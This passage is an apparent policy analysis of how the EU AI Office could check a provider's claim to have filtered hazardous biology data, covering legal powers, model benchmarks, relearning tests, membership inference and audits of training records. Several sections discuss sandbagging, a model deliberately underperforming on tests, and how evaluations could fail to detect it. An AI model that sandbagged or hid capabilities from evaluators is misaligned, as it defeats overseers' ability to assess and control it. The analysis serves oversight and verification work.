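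The same company often provides both the model and the system built on it, so it may be hard in practice to keep inspections of the two separate. The Office may use what it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act, but these include enforcing the duties on models. Officials who found a biology filter's logs while inspecting a chatbot could therefore arguably use them to check a claim in the Model Report.

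The AI Office could not easily plan an inspection to check claims about filtered training data. It must tell the company the subject of the inspection, and its officials may examine only material relevant to their supervision of the system. A company could challenge an inspection of a chatbot if the actual aim was to examine pretraining data. The Office would have a stronger case with a system that generates images, because the July amendment mentions data cleaning as a possible safeguard against sexual deepfakes, but the relevant filter would be the one for sexual images.

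Officials are allowed to enter only premises in the EU, but a provider based elsewhere may keep its data and engineers outside the EU. Remote inspection helps with records, although the Office would still depend on the company to connect it to the right systems.

Article 75a also gives the Office the powers in Article 74 over training data. If a provider built a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, on its own model, the Office could demand the datasets used to develop that system, which might include the model's pretraining data. This route is of little use now, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Office would also have to show that it needed the data to supervise the recruitment tool, and a biology filter has little to do with recruitment.

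The Commission has broader powers in other fields. In competition cases, according to Orrick's guide, it can take statements, enter a company's premises in dawn raids and seize documents. It can also punish a company for destroying evidence. In a case about industrial bags, it raised a company's fine by 10%, or €10.5 million, because an employee had destroyed a document, although the company later produced a copy. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can also conduct interviews and inspections and obtain explanations of a platform's databases and algorithms.

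| Field | On-site inspection | Questions to staff | Data and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, AI Act Articles 91 and 92 | No | Only in voluntary dialogue | Information on request; access to the model; training data not mentioned |
| AI systems that the Office supervises, AI Act Article 75a | Yes, in the EU | Yes, during an inspection | Copies of records; training data of high-risk systems; orders to retain data |
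| Very large platforms and search engines, Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes | Explanations of databases and algorithms |
| Competition law | Yes, including dawn raids | Yes | Copies and seizure of documents |

The most serious gap in checking a filtering claim may be that the AI Office cannot order a model provider to keep its data, since no later inspection could recover deleted documents.

### From the draft to the final rules

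The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) welcomed it as a well-structured framework. The main dispute was over how deeply officials should be able to inspect a model.

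CCIA Europe wanted API access to be the preferred method. BSA asked the Commission to delete source code, weights and employee-level access from the list, and argued in most detail against sharing weights. It said an order to share them would contradict regulators' expectation that providers guard their weights closely, and would encourage similar demands from governments with weaker security. BSA also noted that anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model for other purposes, and that the Code of Practice does not oblige signatories to give weights to evaluators. It proposed alternatives that leave the weights with the provider, such as joint testing or a secure environment.

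Uuk argued for the broad list and cited an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had warned that its tests could not rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. This matters for filtering because a model that hides its knowledge of virology can look the same as one that never learned it. Secure environments could meet many of BSA's concerns and still let experts retrain the model to check for hidden knowledge, if the experts control the tests.

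The final text kept all the disputed forms of access but changed some of the conditions.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Requests from respondents | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and weights | Both on the list | BSA: delete both | Both on the list |
| Employee-level access | On the list | BSA: delete; Uuk: keep | On the list, with the words "not limited to" |
| System state | Inspect and modify | BSA: inspect only | Inspect and modify |
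| Link to the evaluation's purpose | None, according to BSA | BSA: only necessary and proportionate access | Access must be appropriate to the objectives |
| Provider's logs | Disable and remove | CCIA Europe and BSA: delete the rule; Uuk: keep it | Disable |
| Experts' contracts | With the provider, over 12 months | Uuk: cover more kinds of ties, with declarations of interest | With any provider, over at least 12 months, with declarations of interest |
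| Objections to experts | No formal right | CCIA Europe: add a right to object | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Sharing live information through APIs | Commission sets the method | CCIA Europe: consult the provider | Commission may first invite the provider's proposals |
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | CCIA Europe: four weeks | 21 days |

Providers therefore gained procedural protections but not a shorter list. The small logging change helps them, because a provider may have to stop recording but no longer has to remove its logging tools.

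CCIA Europe, BSA and Uuk all commented in detail on the access list, but none asked the Commission to add training data or rule it out. The absence of training data from the final list is therefore weak evidence that the Commission considered including it and decided not to. The contrast with Article 74 is better evidence because it comes from the Act itself.

### Evaluations by December 2026

The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. The formal steps reported by then were requests for information, including some in the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that Euronews described. The Commission might not announce an evaluation when it starts, and the regulation does not require it to publish the results. Uuk had asked for published summaries of the findings.

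The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists "requesting access to a model for evaluations" among the Commission's powers and does not mention access to training data.

The Office is nevertheless considering whether evaluators should see such data. It invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, through the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026. In an embedded evaluation, independent evaluators work with a provider over an extended period and have access much like an employee's, including to internal models, systems, documents and staff. In the call, the Office asks what access would be appropriate and gives training data as one example, alongside internal-only models and incident records.

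An embedded evaluator with that access could search a corpus for hazardous documents and ask the engineers why the filter missed them. The workshop could help the Office describe good practice, which providers might accept voluntarily, but the workshop cannot extend Article 92. If a provider refused to give access to its corpus, the Office would have to persuade a court that the data are part of the model, or ask for them under Article 91.

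## What testing the model can show

The AI Office has a much clearer right to examine a finished model than to see its training data. With full access to a model, including its parameters, and enough computing power to train copies of it further, the Office's experts could measure the model's knowledge of a subject such as virology. They would still have to infer from the results whether the provider filtered the training data.

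The experts would probably start with a multiple-choice benchmark, because it is cheap to run. They could then repeat it on a version of the model that does not refuse questions, ask specialists to question the model, and finally train a copy on the missing subject to see how quickly it learns.

### Proxy benchmarks

Testers can use a proxy benchmark without handling weapons information. The usual choice is WMDP, whose biology part has 1,273 four-option questions.

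Suppose the Office writes 1,000 questions of this type. A model that guesses will get 25% right on average. The standard error, which is how far its score typically falls from that average, is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. About 95% of the time, it would score between about 22% and 28%. A score of 31% is more than four standard errors above chance, and a guessing model would reach it about once in 100,000 attempts.

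The experts could therefore be confident that a model scoring 31% was not simply guessing, but it might know very little. If it knew 80 of the 1,000 answers and guessed the rest, it would get about 310 right. It might even know no virology. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions.

EleutherAI made two harder versions of the test for this reason. One has 868 questions and leaves out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and presents each answer separately, so the model cannot compare the options. The score on this version depends on the probability the model assigns to each answer.

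EleutherAI used these tests in *Deep Ignorance*, its August 2025 study of how filtering affects a model. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. The one trained on unfiltered data scored about 50% on the original WMDP biology test. The others were trained on filtered data, and the stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. When the team presented the answers separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

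EleutherAI's results are good evidence that filtering can work, but it drew its list of blocked terms from 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP, the benchmark used to test the model. A provider that did the same could get a low WMDP score and still leave other hazardous subjects in its data. The Office would learn more from questions the provider had never seen, which would also keep the model from learning the answers during training.

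### Versions without refusals

Refusals can lower a knowledgeable model's score. If a model that could score 85% refused 70% of the questions, and the software counted each refusal as a wrong answer, its score would be 25.5%. The testers should therefore count refusals separately. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, does this for several models and reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused only 0.6% of the WMDP biology questions, too few to affect its score much.

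For more sensitive questions, testers need a version of the model that answers everything. Providers often make such a "helpful-only" version for their own tests. Under Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories commit to giving independent external evaluators the version "with the fewest safety mitigations", such as the helpful-only version if one exists. The commitment covers monitoring after release, and it does not apply to a model that the company classes as similarly safe to an earlier one. The Code's appendix on testing also mentions this version, along with access to raw outputs such as the probabilities behind each answer. This access lets testers see which option the model rates as most likely, even if it would normally decline to answer. If no helpful-only version exists, experts with the model's parameters can train the refusals away.

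A refusal is not evidence that the model knows the answer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, tested whether filtered models could learn to refuse medical questions. Models trained with token filtering learned this better than the unfiltered model did. A provider could therefore filter a subject out of the training data and also train the model to refuse questions about it, and from outside those refusals would look the same as the refusals of a model that knows the subject.

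### Testing by specialists

Multiple-choice tests show whether a model recognises a fact. Specialists can also test whether it can explain a problem, spot a mistake or help someone who is stuck. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the filtered models scored near chance on medical entrance and licensing exams. When the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, wrote their own answers to consumers' medical questions, token filtering made those answers about ten times less correct. Filtering whole documents had a milder effect, and exam scores alone would have hidden much of this difference.

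Amazon combined several methods to test its Nova 2.0 Lite model, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). One of its automated tests involved solving problems with virology laboratory protocols, on which expert virologists average 22.1% with internet access. A model that scored 22% would roughly match the experts, so the Office would need to know how people score on a test before taking a low score as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Amazon also used independent "uplift" studies, which examine how much a model helps people beyond what public tools offer. These studies are useful for judging risk but of little use for checking a filter, because people's results also depend on their skill and on any search tool they use.

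Specialists can also test how far the gap in a model's knowledge extends. A narrow filter should leave a model competent in neighbouring subjects. EleutherAI's filtered models, for example, kept their knowledge of school and college biology. If a model did badly on cell biology and immunology as well as on the subject the provider says it filtered, specialists would suspect it was generally weak at biology, or that the filter had removed much more than the provider said.

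The gap may be smaller for some kinds of hazard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. If a provider claims to have removed one specialised technique but not the knowledge around it, specialists may find only a small effect even if the filter ran as described.

### Further training

If a safeguard only hides a model's knowledge, a little further training should restore it. A model that never acquired the knowledge should take longer to learn it. The experts can test this by training a copy of the model on proxy material and measuring its score as training proceeds.

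EleutherAI trained copies of its models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the benchmark's subjects, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards applied after pretraining. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. It is a form of unlearning, meaning that it suppresses knowledge the model already has.

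The team then trained copies on ordinary text that had nothing to do with biology. The filtered models' scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the hidden knowledge returned. This second experiment would be especially useful to the Office because it requires no hazardous or even biological material, and because if a model's knowledge of virology improves after training on unrelated articles, the knowledge must have been there already.

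The results of training the model on the missing subject are harder to interpret, because the experts have to decide what counts as slow learning. The speed depends on the size of the model, the quality of the material and the training settings. For comparison, the experts could train another copy of the model on invented facts, which it cannot have seen. If the model learned virology much faster than the invented facts, it probably had some of the knowledge already. This comparison would be rough, since virology connects to ordinary biology and is easier to learn than arbitrary facts.

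Slow learning can also have causes other than filtering. *DETER* combined a filter with active suppression, in which the developer repeatedly trains the model away from a subject during pretraining. To match an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained with both methods needed over 20 times as much further training on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone. If a provider used both methods, its model could therefore learn the subject very slowly even if the filter was mediocre.

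Another method keeps the hazardous documents in the training data but confines what the model learns from them to a part that the developer can delete. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a version that Anthropic developed with the research company AE Studio. When the model trains on a virology text, only the extra neurons reserved for virology can change. After those neurons were deleted, the model was about as resistant to relearning the knowledge through further training as a model trained on filtered data.

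For biological models, the experts may also need to examine the model's internal activity. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had excluded some hazardous data from training. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, on Evo 2's internal activity without changing the model itself. The probe could predict virulence and the effects of mutations about as well as it could from an unfiltered model. This may not hold for chatbots, because Evo 2 does not learn from ordinary text, but it shows that a model can contain more information than its outputs reveal.

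### What a low score can mean

A model that scores 25% on the Office's test might have been trained on filtered data. The same score could also result from refusals, unlearning, removal of part of the model, a general weakness in biology, or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging).

The table shows how each cause would probably affect the later tests. The entries on filtering and unlearning are based on EleutherAI's results, those on a deleted part are based on Anthropic's, and the rest are inferences.

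| Cause of the low score | Version without refusals | After training on unrelated text | After training on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Stays low | Stays low | Rises slowly |
| Refusals | Rises | May rise | Rises quickly |
| Unlearning | Stays low | Often rises | Rises quickly |
| Deliberate underperformance | May stay low | Uncertain | Probably rises quickly |
| Deleted part of the model | Stays low | Stays low | Rises slowly |
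| General weakness in biology | Stays low | Stays low | Rises slowly |

Test scores can sometimes reveal sandbagging. A model that recognises the right answers and avoids them will score below chance. On 1,000 four-option questions, a score of 20% would be more than three standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that sandbagged by answering at random would score about 25%, so its score would not reveal the sandbagging. The experts could then train a copy of the model on a few hundred questions with their correct answers and test it on different ones. That much training can get a model to use knowledge it already has, but it can't teach the model the rest of virology, so a large improvement would suggest that the model had been sandbagging.

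Testers can fairly easily rule out general weakness by testing the model on neighbouring subjects. It is harder to rule out that the provider deleted part of the model, because the model would then behave as if the provider had filtered the data. The difference would hardly matter to officials who only want to know whether the model is dangerous. But if the provider had told them that the documents were never in the training data, that statement would be false, and none of these tests would reveal it.

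### What a high score can mean

OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of gpt-oss. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the larger gpt-oss model scored 86.3% on WMDP's biology questions and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4%, each with a margin of error of about two points. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites 2025 research that found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss.

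This is reason to doubt that the filter had much effect on the knowledge WMDP measures. As with Meta's Muse Spark, the score does not disprove the provider's statement. But a score of 86% would greatly weaken a provider's claim to the Office that its filter had made a model ignorant of WMDP's subjects.

A filter can run as described and still miss enough material for the model to learn from, and models sometimes need surprisingly little. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 was trained on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and researchers could still get it to produce some basic French. If the provider filtered only the pretraining data, later stages of training can also introduce the material.

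A model may still learn a fact after the documents that state it are removed from its training data. *Under the Influence* (2026) trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, on two collections of text, with and without the documents that supported certain facts. Removing those documents lowered accuracy on questions about the facts by only 3.7 points for one collection and 3.2 for the other. For the first collection, the full model had learned only 52 facts that the filtered model had not. The filtered models did better on some kinds of question. These were everyday facts, which probably leave traces throughout a collection of text. A laboratory technique that appears in only a few papers might be easier to remove.

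A capable model might also infer facts that were filtered out of its training data. Most of the 2026 evidence comes from studies of unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested whether models could still reach suppressed facts through questions that take several steps of reasoning. They often could, and this sometimes recovered the facts more easily than direct questions did. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps the facts a model still holds and looks for combinations that would let someone reconstruct the one it is meant to have lost. A filtered model should be open to the same kind of inference, but these studies don't show how often it would happen, because an unlearned model may also retain the fact itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from the harmless data that a filter lets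 through.

Testers can control what information is in the prompt to rule it out as the source of a model's correct answers. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract, so filtering does not stop a model from using information that a user or a search tool supplies. Circuit breaking limited this, but no safeguard in the study held up against an attacker who supplied the abstract and also trained the model further.

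To test the filter, the Office should therefore disable search and leave reference material out of the questions. It should allow both when measuring how dangerous the product is, but a high score would then not show whether the filter worked. EleutherAI adds that search makes the model less important, because people could use the same search tool directly. That is less reassuring if the model can interpret what it finds better than the person can. Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has since warned that companies may be overestimating how robust filtering is. He expects that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

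### The missing unfiltered model

To tell how much a filter affected a model's score, the experts would need to know what the model would have scored without it. Chen and colleagues and EleutherAI could measure this because they trained filtered and unfiltered models side by side. The provider of a large commercial model usually trains it only once, and Anthropic describes the cost of training two versions of a frontier model as prohibitive.

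The model version that Measure 3.5 provides does not solve this, because a filter applied before pretraining affects every version.

A comparison also needs enough questions. The filtered and unfiltered models that Chen and colleagues trained differed by only 2.9 points on WMDP. If the Office gave each model the same 1,000 questions and treated the results as independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, so a 2.9-point gap could easily be due to chance. The Office would need about 2,000 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors, though it might need fewer if it compared the models' answers question by question.

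Without an unfiltered version of the model, the experts could compare it with the provider's previous model or a competitor's. Both comparisons are weak because the previous model probably differs in size and training method as well as in its data, and the competitor may also have filtered its data.

A better substitute would be a pair of small models, one trained on a sample of the filtered data and the other on a sample of the original data. The provider would have to agree to train them or give the Office the data. The experts would then have to judge whether the result also holds for a model hundreds of times larger.

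The evidence on how filtering's effect changes with model size is encouraging but incomplete. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering had more effect as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Anthropic and AE Studio found that their own method matched filtering at each of seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and that the gap between models with and without the hazardous knowledge widened as the models grew.

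These results suggest that testing a pair of small models might understate a filter's effect on a large one. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* asks whether larger models need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example. If so, the few documents that a filter misses could matter more in larger models. The models in these experiments are too small to settle the question for those that concern the Office most.

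Anthropic's method could supply the missing comparison. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes an 800-million-parameter model with separate parts for four subjects, including one part trained on virology papers. The developer can switch each part on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. The Office could test the model with and without its virology part, and the complete version would arguably be the one with the fewest mitigations under Measure 3.5. But this would measure the effect of removing that part, not of filtering the data, and Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models.

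### Tests for a particular text

The Office may also want to know whether a particular text was in the training data, for example a paper that the provider says it removed. Researchers call this membership inference. Most methods work because models tend to predict text they were trained on more accurately than new text. The tester needs the probability the model assigns to each token, which full access would provide.

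To measure how reliable the methods are, researchers need a model whose training data is public. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used the openly documented OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. It tested 18 methods on texts from nine parts of the training data and on texts that had not been in it. The two groups were matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality.

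The results are AUC values. AUC is the probability that a method scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The best methods reached 0.68. One of them, which is also among the oldest and simplest, compares how well the model predicts a text with how far ordinary compression software can shrink it.

The results were worse for the data that matters most here. On pretraining data, no method averaged more than about 0.61. A biology filter would mostly be looking for academic papers, and on these the methods that did best overall averaged 0.50, no better than guessing. Averages reached 0.90 on collections of mathematics exercises. Larger models were easier to test up to 13 billion parameters, but results improved little further at 32 billion.

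An AUC of 0.68 is too low to support an accusation about a single document. For example, the Office might test 1,000 papers that a provider claims to have removed, 50 of which were in fact in the training data. If testers accept false alarms on 5% of the absent papers and the scores follow a normal distribution, the method would flag about 8 of the 50 papers that were present and about 48 of the 950 that were not, so about six out of seven accusations would be wrong.

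*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains why pretraining data is so difficult to detect. Each document is a tiny part of an enormous collection, so it leaves only a faint signal. Language is also repetitive, and a paper that was never in the data may overlap heavily with a review article that was. A paraphrase can also contain all of a paper's sensitive information without matching its wording, so the Office could correctly conclude that the original paper was absent even though the model had learned its contents from a paraphrase.

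A model's word-for-word reproduction of a long and distinctive passage is much stronger evidence that it was trained on the source document, although it may have learned the passage from a copy or a quotation elsewhere. Models cannot recite most of the documents they were trained on, so the Office could not conclude anything from a model's failure to recite one.

Testing many documents together would help in principle. Even if a method can barely tell one paper from another, a small difference between the averages of two large groups can be statistically clear. The Office would need a second group of papers that were certainly absent from the training data but otherwise similar to the first. Such a group is hard to assemble because the methods are sensitive to any mismatch. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching their two groups, one method's AUC rose by 0.42 on one kind of data and another's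 fell by 0.31. Papers published after the model's training ended would certainly be absent, but they would differ in date. To confirm that older papers were absent, someone would have to search the training data.

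## Checking the training data and the records

Searching the training data could answer questions that tests of the model leave open. The AI Office would probably need the provider's agreement, because Article 92 does not clearly cover the data. With access, the Office's experts could find out which data trained the released model, obtain the filter's code and logs, rerun the filter on a sample, and use their own classifier to search the data the filter kept. Biologists with security clearance could then read what that classifier flagged and a sample of what the filter had removed. This would come closer to verification than any other check, because the experts, rather than the provider, would choose the documents.

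The imaginary provider from earlier has 10 billion documents, 100,000 of them hazardous. It tells the Office that its filter caught 95% of the hazardous ones, which would leave 5,000.

### Fixing the data set

The provider should first give the Office a numbered list of every document used to train the released model, at every stage, with a hash of each file. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, and changing a single letter produces a different code. Once the Office has the hashes, the provider cannot alter a file unnoticed. The Office should draw its random sample only after it has the list, because otherwise the provider could clean up the chosen documents before handing them over.

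If a document in the sample is missing, the experts should record it as missing and refuse a substitute. In an ongoing copyright case brought by The New York Times and other news publishers, a court in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' request for sanctions, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers argue that this skewed the sample. This is only one side's account, but anyone who lets the other party replace missing items risks a skewed sample.

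### Rerunning the filter

The experts would next need the filter's code, any list of blocked terms, the trained classifier, the cutoff and the logs. They could then rerun the filter on a random sample of the final training data. If the provider filtered all the data as described, every document should pass. Scores can shift slightly between computers, so a document just above the cutoff is weak evidence of a problem. A document far above the cutoff suggests that the filter skipped that document or that the provider used a different version of the filter.

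This test is good at finding gaps in coverage. The hypothetical filter removed about 10.1 million documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, most of them harmless. Suppose the provider forgot to run it on a dataset that makes up 1% of the training data. About one in 1,000 documents in that dataset would score above the cutoff, and these would make up about one in 100,000 documents in the whole corpus. A random sample of 3 million documents would contain about 30 of them.

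The experts have to rerun every step of the filter, not just the classifier. In EleutherAI's pipeline, about 91.6% of the pretraining documents never reached the classifier because they contained too few blocked terms. An auditor who ran only the classifier might find hazardous documents among these and wrongly conclude that EleutherAI had not run its filter.

Computing power would not be a serious obstacle to checking a sample. EleutherAI estimates that its classifier used 0.83% as much computing power as training did, and a sample of 3 million documents is 0.03% of a 10-billion-document corpus.

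### Searching with a second classifier

Rerunning the filter cannot reveal documents it is unable to recognise. To find those, the experts need a second classifier trained on examples from biologists who have not seen the provider's examples, because two classifiers trained on the same examples would probably miss the same documents. The *DETER* experiment had this weakness. It also used outside collections and benchmarks, but their coverage was "complementary but not exhaustive".

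The experts can estimate the second classifier's recall by hiding known hazardous documents among ordinary ones. If they hide 500, in several languages and formats, and the classifier flags 450, its recall for documents of those kinds is about 90%.

They can then run it on a random sample of the training data. Biologists should read each flagged document in full and mark the hazardous passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites earlier research showing that unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents, so a classifier that gives a long textbook a single score could easily miss a dangerous paragraph in it.

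### What a clean sample can show

If a share *p* of the documents is hazardous, the chance that *n* random documents include none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If the experts find no hazardous documents among the *n*, they can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below about 3/*n*.

To show that fewer than one document in a million is hazardous, the experts would have to check 3 million documents and find no hazardous ones. If the second classifier catches only 90% of hazardous documents, they would need to check about 3.3 million. If it flags 0.1% of the 3.3 million, the biologists would have to read about 3,300 documents. At five minutes each, that would take one person 275 hours, or about seven weeks.

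A limit of one hazardous document in a million still allows 10,000 of them in a corpus of 10 billion. The table shows the work needed for other limits, assuming that the classifier has 90% recall and flags 0.1% of documents, and that the experts find nothing hazardous.

| Hazardous documents that could remain in 10 billion | Random documents to scan | Flagged documents to read |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (as many as before filtering) | 330,000 | 330 |
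| 10,000 | 3.3 million | 3,300 |
| 5,000 | 6.7 million | 6,700 |
| 1,000 | 33 million | 33,000 |

The experts may well find a hazardous document even if the provider is honest. If 5,000 remain, a sample of 3.3 million documents would contain one or two on average, and the experts would have about a 78% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would raise the upper limit from 10,000 to nearly 16,000 but would be consistent with the provider's claim.

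The sample is more useful for exposing a large error. If the filter caught only 60% of the hazardous documents, 40,000 would remain, and the experts would expect to find about 12. If the provider's claim were true, they would expect one or two, so the provider could hardly attribute 12 to chance. The Office should decide before the search how many hazardous documents would contradict the claim, so that neither side can argue about the threshold afterwards.

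Scanning more documents does not lower the limit on what remains if the biologists read the same number. If the classifier scanned the whole corpus, it would flag about 10 million documents. If the biologists read 3,300 of these at random and found nothing, the limit would still be about 10,000. A more precise classifier that flagged a tenth as many documents with the same recall would cut the reading to a tenth. The biologists could also read the highest-scoring documents first, which is the quickest way to find a serious failure but would not give a limit on what remains.

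All these limits depend on the second classifier's recall, which the experts measured on documents they already knew about. If both classifiers miss a kind of document that nobody thought to include in the test, the true number could be higher than the limit.

### What the filter removed

A sample of the removed documents would show what the filter targeted. If the provider says it targeted weapons-related biology but the sample is mostly pornography, either the claim is wrong or the provider sent the wrong file.

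The sample also lets the experts estimate recall on real documents. Suppose they read 10,000 of the 10.1 million removed documents and judge 94 hazardous. That implies the filter removed about 95,000 hazardous documents in total. If a clean search of the remaining data shows that at most 10,000 are left, the filter caught at least about 90% of the hazardous documents. Reading 10,000 documents is less work than it sounds, because most would be obviously harmless.

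Without the removed documents, the experts could still estimate the maximum number of hazardous documents left in the data, but they could not work out what share the filter caught or how much harmless biology text it deleted.

### Whether the data shown are the data used

These results apply to the released model only if the same data trained it, and this is the weakest part of the check. A dishonest provider could show the Office a clean corpus and hide another. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes one way to do this: a developer trains on its private data first and on the declared data afterwards. An honest provider could also show the wrong corpus by mistake, since teams may keep several versions and the archived one could be later and cleaner than the one that trained the model.

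The Office would have to rely mainly on ordinary business records. Training logs can list the files that the software read and the number of tokens it processed. If the logs show 15 trillion tokens and the declared corpus contains 12 trillion, the provider must explain the difference. It may have used some documents twice or left a dataset off the list. But the provider writes and stores these logs, so someone there could edit them to hide a dataset.

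Hashes are stronger evidence if someone outside the company received them at the time of training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers save the training code, the order of the data and regular snapshots of the model, and that the body checking the developers hold only hashes of these files. The hashes reveal nothing about the data, so a provider could send them to the Office without exposing trade secrets. If the Office later obtained the files, it could confirm that nobody had changed them. However, a matching hash does not show that the training software read the file, and a hash that the provider calculates two years after training proves only that the file has not changed since the calculation.

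Storage records can show when someone created, copied or deleted a dataset. They are more convincing if they come from a cloud company that rents storage to the provider, because the provider does not control the records. Not every provider rents its storage, and cloud companies may keep access records only for a limited time.

Staff could explain which dataset the team used and why, but the AI Office cannot require a model provider's employees to answer questions. Even a court can struggle to get a clear account. News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. They allege that OpenAI had in fact already searched for their articles, and that they learned this only in April 2026, when OpenAI's designated witness testified for a second time on the court's orders.

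Internal messages may be more candid than official answers, since staff write them for each other. In October 2025 the same court ordered OpenAI to hand over Slack messages and emails about its training process (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion*, 2025). The Commission could try to request similar messages under Article 91.

If the provider saved snapshots of the model during training, the experts could also repeat part of the training. They would start from one snapshot, train it on the data the provider says came next, and compare the result with the following snapshot, a method described in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. A large difference means the records are wrong. The experts could repeat only a few short stretches of a large training run, and they would need the provider's computers, the snapshots and the exact order of the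 data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes protocols by which a developer could prove which data produced a model, but this remains a research method.

With good records, the Office could probably detect a careless mistake or a lie that a provider invented after training. A provider that planned the deception before training and kept a consistent set of false records would be much harder to catch.

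### Objections to opening the data

Even if a provider's training data is too large to hand over in full, a random sample would be manageable. In a joint letter with News Plaintiffs to the New York court in November 2024, OpenAI put the size of the training data in dispute at several hundred terabytes of text. Copying all of it would be impractical. But if 10 billion documents took up 300 terabytes, 3.3 million random ones would take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Searches of the whole corpus, for example for a particular paper, would have to run on the provider's own machines.

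Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because a corpus reveals what a company collected and how it chose among sources. Article 78 of the Act protects this information, and the European Commission's independent experts must also follow the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy. The Office also needs to keep very little of the data. It could record how many documents the experts read, how many they judged hazardous, and the reference numbers of those documents.

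Training data also contains personal information. A provider could remove names before the review, but heavy redaction can make data useless. OpenAI used an AI tool to redact the 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and News Plaintiffs report that the tool made more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation. They quote the judge as calling the data "unusable". It would be better for a few experts to read the original documents on a locked computer without taking copies.

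The same arrangement reduces the copyright problem, because the provider would not have to give anyone copies of other people's books and articles. It doesn't remove the provider's worry that a record of what the experts saw could help rights holders sue.

The file of removed documents is itself a safety risk. The imaginary provider's file contains about 95,000 hazardous documents, which would be useful for weapons research to anyone who stole the file and could sort it. The provider would have a good reason not to send the file to Brussels, and some reason not to keep it at all. The Office could address the first concern by having cleared experts read the documents where they are stored. Removing the most dangerous documents before the review would defeat its purpose, because the experts would no longer see what the filter caught.

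### Records that no longer exist

EU rules do not clearly require a provider to keep the documents it filtered out, and training data can be deleted before a dispute reaches court. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that follows copyright cases against AI companies, reproduces a timeline of two OpenAI datasets, Books1 and Books2. OpenAI stopped training on them in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022, more than a year before the Authors Guild sued.

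Annese's *NYC judge* reports that the two datasets are believed to have contained more than 100,000 books. OpenAI told the court that it deleted them because of "non-use", and that they are the only training datasets it has deleted. The judge found that OpenAI had changed its position several times on whether lawyer-client confidentiality covered its reasons for deleting them. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal.

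These were datasets that OpenAI had used for training. A provider has even less reason to store documents that it deliberately left out.

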